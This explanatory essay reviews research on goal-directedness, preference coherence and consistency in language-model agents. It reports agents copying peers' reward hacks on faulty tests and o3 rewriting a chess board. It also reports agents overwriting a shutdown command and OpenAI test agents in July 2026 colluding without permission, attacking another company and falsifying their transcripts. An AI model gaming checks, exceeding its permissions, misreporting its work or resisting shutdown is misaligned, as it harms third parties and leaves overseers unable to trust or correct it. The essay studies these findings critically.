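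In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one step at a time. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze with only one route between any two squares. The researchers generated ten random grids for each of the 30 combinations and ran the model ten times on each grid.

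Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with those of a search program that always finds a shortest route. The model chose an optimal move every time on open floors but only about two-thirds of the time in full mazes, and it did worse on larger grids. A low score in a large maze could mean that the model had stopped pursuing the goal or that it was lost, so they also changed the grids in ways that left the difficulty the same. They reflected each grid, turned it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures, which is some evidence that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidents of layout. But averages can hide a bias. If goals were as often on the left as on the right, a model that favoured the right would do better on some reflected grids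 and worse on others, leaving its average unchanged.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. A planner would do this, but so would a system that tends to collect keys even when they are useless. To distinguish the two, the researchers removed the door and left the key where it was. The model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs, whereas a model with no tendency to collect keys would have done so in about half.

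So the model mostly behaved like a planner, but it also had a weaker tendency to go towards keys, which nobody had asked for. The researchers suspect this tendency came from training text in which keys usually mean progress in a game. Someone who had seen the model only in the grid with the door would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Reading the model's map

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid and was right about 70 per cent of the time. Its best estimates of the model's own position and the goal's were off by less than two steps on average, though it often missed walls. On grids where this probe was right 76 per cent of the time, a simpler one was right only 39 per cent of the time, so the information was there in a form that was hard to extract.

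After the model wrote out its reasoning, the map became harder to read, but the next move became easier to predict. A probe could predict that move 66 per cent of the time, up from 42 per cent before the reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, the probe could also predict the first five moves exactly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

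A model that makes a wrong move may still be pursuing its goal, but with a mistaken belief about the grid. We can test this by using a probe to recover a map of what the model seems to believe. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the recovered map. This is suggestive, but some of the matches must be luck, since two of the four possible moves are often right on an open floor. In full mazes, the figure fell to 37 per cent. The model's moves also fitted the true grid better than they fitted the recovered map (87 per cent against 82), so the probe probably missed some of the information the model had.

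It is less clear which of this information affects the model's choices. When the researchers edited the model's internal activity to represent the goal in a new location, its choices changed only if they edited every layer at once. They saw no effect when they edited a single layer at the places where their probes had found the map.

### Ability and willingness

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved if it had used its abilities fully:

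*goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result for its ability − random result)*

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It doesn't know the blocks' heights, but it can measure them as often as it likes with an unreliable ruler. Suppose that choosing at random gives a tower of 15 cm, that the model could reach 18 cm by measuring as well as it can, and that it reaches 17 cm. It has gained 2 cm of a possible 3 cm, so its score is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. A less capable model that could reach only 16 cm scores 1 if it reaches that height.

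The researchers estimated what each model could do by giving it the parts of the task separately, such as finding the height of a single block, and then simulating the whole task as if the model did each part as well as it had in isolation. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

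The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order by how often they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. If that holds up more widely, we can use a model's willingness on one task to predict its willingness on another. But Everitt and colleagues used only one toy world, and they measured only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, in which case a model that stops measuring early is successfully pursuing that goal instead. The models are also old, and some agents built since then have pursued goals very persistently.

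### Do models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had put in the instructions. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to say which it preferred by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked every question in both orders, then looked for utilities that fitted the answers:

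*P(model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )*

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average utility of 0, and the square root is 1, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

Such utilities fitted larger models better. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples contained a cycle, the pattern that would let a van dealer take a buyer's money, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. When models answered questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest picked the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

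Forced choice makes preferences look more complete than they may be. Thornley's agent with a preferential gap between a northern and a southern delivery cannot express that gap if it must answer "A" or "B". Thornley's test of slightly improving one option could detect the gap, but Mazeika and colleagues instead treated decisiveness as the sign of completeness. Averaging over the two orders in which the options are presented also makes a model that always picks the first option appear indifferent, even though it has revealed no attitude to the outcomes.

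The lack of cycles in a model's preferences is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because any rule that gives each description a number will avoid cycles, even one that scores how cheerful the wording is. It is harder to explain in this way how larger models responded to short stories in which one situation probably leads to a good ending and another to a bad one. The models valued the situations in line with the endings they led to, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so the models seem to have valued the situations as means to those endings.

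The models may not act on these preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny having any such preference if someone asks it directly. If it does, the two measures of its preferences fail Chang's overlap condition.

### Mistakes that do not add up to a goal

Coherence looks different if we ask a model the same hard question thirty times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts:

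*error = bias² + variance*

*incoherence = variance ÷ error*

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and all variance if its wrong answers scatter around the right one. Someone who fears that AI will competently pursue the wrong goal expects its errors to be mostly bias.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Hard questions take longer, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared each model's shorter and longer attempts at the same science question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but more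 incoherent on the hardest, though the second effect was less clear.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.04 and 0.06. The larger model is more accurate and more consistent, but its incoherence is 60 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the smaller one. The tasks in the study had clear right answers that the models' training gave them no reason to avoid. The researchers expect bias to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing.

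The two studies can both be right. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' stated preferences were consistent, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that models behaved inconsistently over many steps. Similarly, someone may rank holiday destinations consistently and still get a different clue wrong each time they try the same crossword. The finding about behavior is more relevant to a system that will run for days.

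### The same model in different company

If a goal belongs to a model, the model should keep it across situations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this for cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program for a problem whose test was faulty, so every correct program would fail it. Its instructions were to avoid tricks for passing the test and to report any task it couldn't complete. Agents running on the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone.

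Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. These agents all ran on the same model and had the same rule in their instructions.

Part of that gap could reflect something else that neighbours shared, such as a problem that made cheating tempting. The experiments in which Vaid controlled what agents saw are firmer evidence. In one of them, agents read a record of their teammates' work that included between zero and three cheats marked as accepted:

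| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The wording of the instructions also mattered. When the instructions said that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

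We could still say that gpt-5.6-luna has one steady aim, to get its work accepted, and that the record only changes its beliefs about what the system will accept. This explains why marking a cheat as accepted increased copying so much, but not why most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected. Those agents may have been imitating the only visible code that passed the test. Both explanations are probably partly true, and under either one, testing the model alone would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

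Behaviour also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of record and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The difference doesn't follow company lines, since Vaid mentions a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. The effect of a bad influence lasted in some settings but not others. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. But agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not.

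Agents in the same situation can also behave differently. In a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents proving theorems, 14 per cent cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. About 24 per cent warned the others, complained or checked for fakes, the technology site tbreak reports. A phrase such as "this model's goal" therefore can't predict anything without at least a description of the circumstances and how often the behaviour occurs.

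### Lessons from Washoe and Nim

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people thought that apes were about to master language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped so too, until he recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. Nim's longest sequence was sixteen signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

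*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, has repeated the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. It criticizes the field for relying on anecdotes, omitting control conditions, leaving its theories unclear, and using words such as "pretending" that assume what a study should establish. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him that it was visually impaired. People who repeat the story seldom add that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

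Summerfield and colleagues criticize experiments in which researchers tell a model to solve as many problems as possible and also to let itself be shut down, then report that it sometimes avoids shutdown. They suggest running the same test with a harmless conflict, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert and a hint that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, the shutdown result shows trouble with conflicting instructions rather than anything specific to survival. They also compare a language model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how he behaves offstage.

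One of the criticised papers describes its single case of deception as an "existence proof" and makes no claim about how common such behaviour is. That is a fair defence, because if a model has blackmailed someone even in a contrived story, we know that its training did not rule blackmail out. But a single case does not help anyone forecast how common such behaviour will be. Comparing a model to an actor also offers limited comfort, since a model that plays a saboteur with access to a real computer does real damage.

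A negative finding about the models of 2025 may not apply to their successors, whereas Terrace's conclusion about chimpanzees has lasted because chimpanzees have not changed. Some later research has also met the critics' standards. Vaid, for example, fixed his predictions and analysis before running each experiment and changed one feature at a time. Some of the most worrying behaviour since then has occurred in situations that nobody had designed to tempt the model.

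### Inferring motives after the fact

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks began communicating without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain why. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

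METR concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They didn't need to steal the answers to their tasks, because they had already found a way to produce them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and their reasoning showed that they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether it was right. As far as the investigators knew, OpenAI had not included such a check. We could hardly have inferred the agents' motive from their actions alone, because the attack makes sense only given their false belief about the scoring.

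A model's stated reasoning can leave out what actually influenced the model. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. METR had far too much material for people to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable".

Other researchers put more weight on peer influence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes an agent that recognised the attack as out of bounds and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Redwood suggests that training models to assist other agents may have given them a general habit of doing what their peers do. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents probably would not have found each other unless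 they were already looking for a way to cheat, so their peers may have been more an excuse than a motive. If the agents wanted a passing score, removing impossible tasks should help a great deal, but if they were imitating their peers, keeping them apart should help more.

### Scoring three early predictions

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. He reasoned that all three help with almost any goal. Evidence from existing models partly supports this prediction. Models do use means that nobody offered them. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games against a strong chess program, and the agents of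 July 2026 went much further. On preserving goals, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though they add that this is not evidence of active resistance.

The evidence on self-protection is weaker. Some models have overwritten a shutdown command, but those experiments did not include the dessert test. In the July incident, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), some agents risked their own chance of success to help the group. One was asked to accept "permadeath", and a peer argued that its sacrifice could "save hundreds". Omohundro's theory is consistent with this, since it describes self-protection only as a means to other goals. But because the theory fits both self-protection and sacrifice, observing either is little evidence for it.

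Omohundro named specific kinds of behaviour long before any system could have shown them. He did not specify when they would appear, how often, or how advanced a system had to be, so no single well-behaved model could have refuted him. When language models do show these behaviours, the cause may not be the one he gave, because the models learn from text in which people try to stay alive, scheme and seize resources.

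In 2021, Yudkowsky made a prediction that was more specific about mechanism. He expected a capable network, when dividing resources, to roughly multiply weights on outcomes by weights on possible futures. Consistent with this, Mazeika and colleagues found that probes could recover utilities from the internal activity of larger models, and that those models valued gambles at close to the average utility of the results. But the central claim is untested, because the models compared descriptions and had no resources to divide, and nobody showed a network doing the multiplication.

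In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, which predicts that the more intelligent an entity is, the less a single goal explains its behaviour. This is nearly the opposite of what a believer in coherence would expect, and the evidence partly supports it too. Errors became less coherent as models reasoned for longer, but larger models were more coherent on easy questions and had more orderly stated preferences. The July incident seems to count against the theory, since hundreds of agents worked on one project for days. However, many of their tasks were impossible, so trying to pass them was no longer the same as doing the work, and Hägele and colleagues had already warned that systematic errors could dominate when developers reward the wrong thing.

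The theory predicted a clear direction, so it is easier to refute than Omohundro's, but it did not specify how to measure coherence. Sohl-Dickstein first used surveys in which people ranked animals, machines and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. He later helped design the split into bias and variance. A measure chosen by someone who expected the opposite result would be a harder test of the theory.
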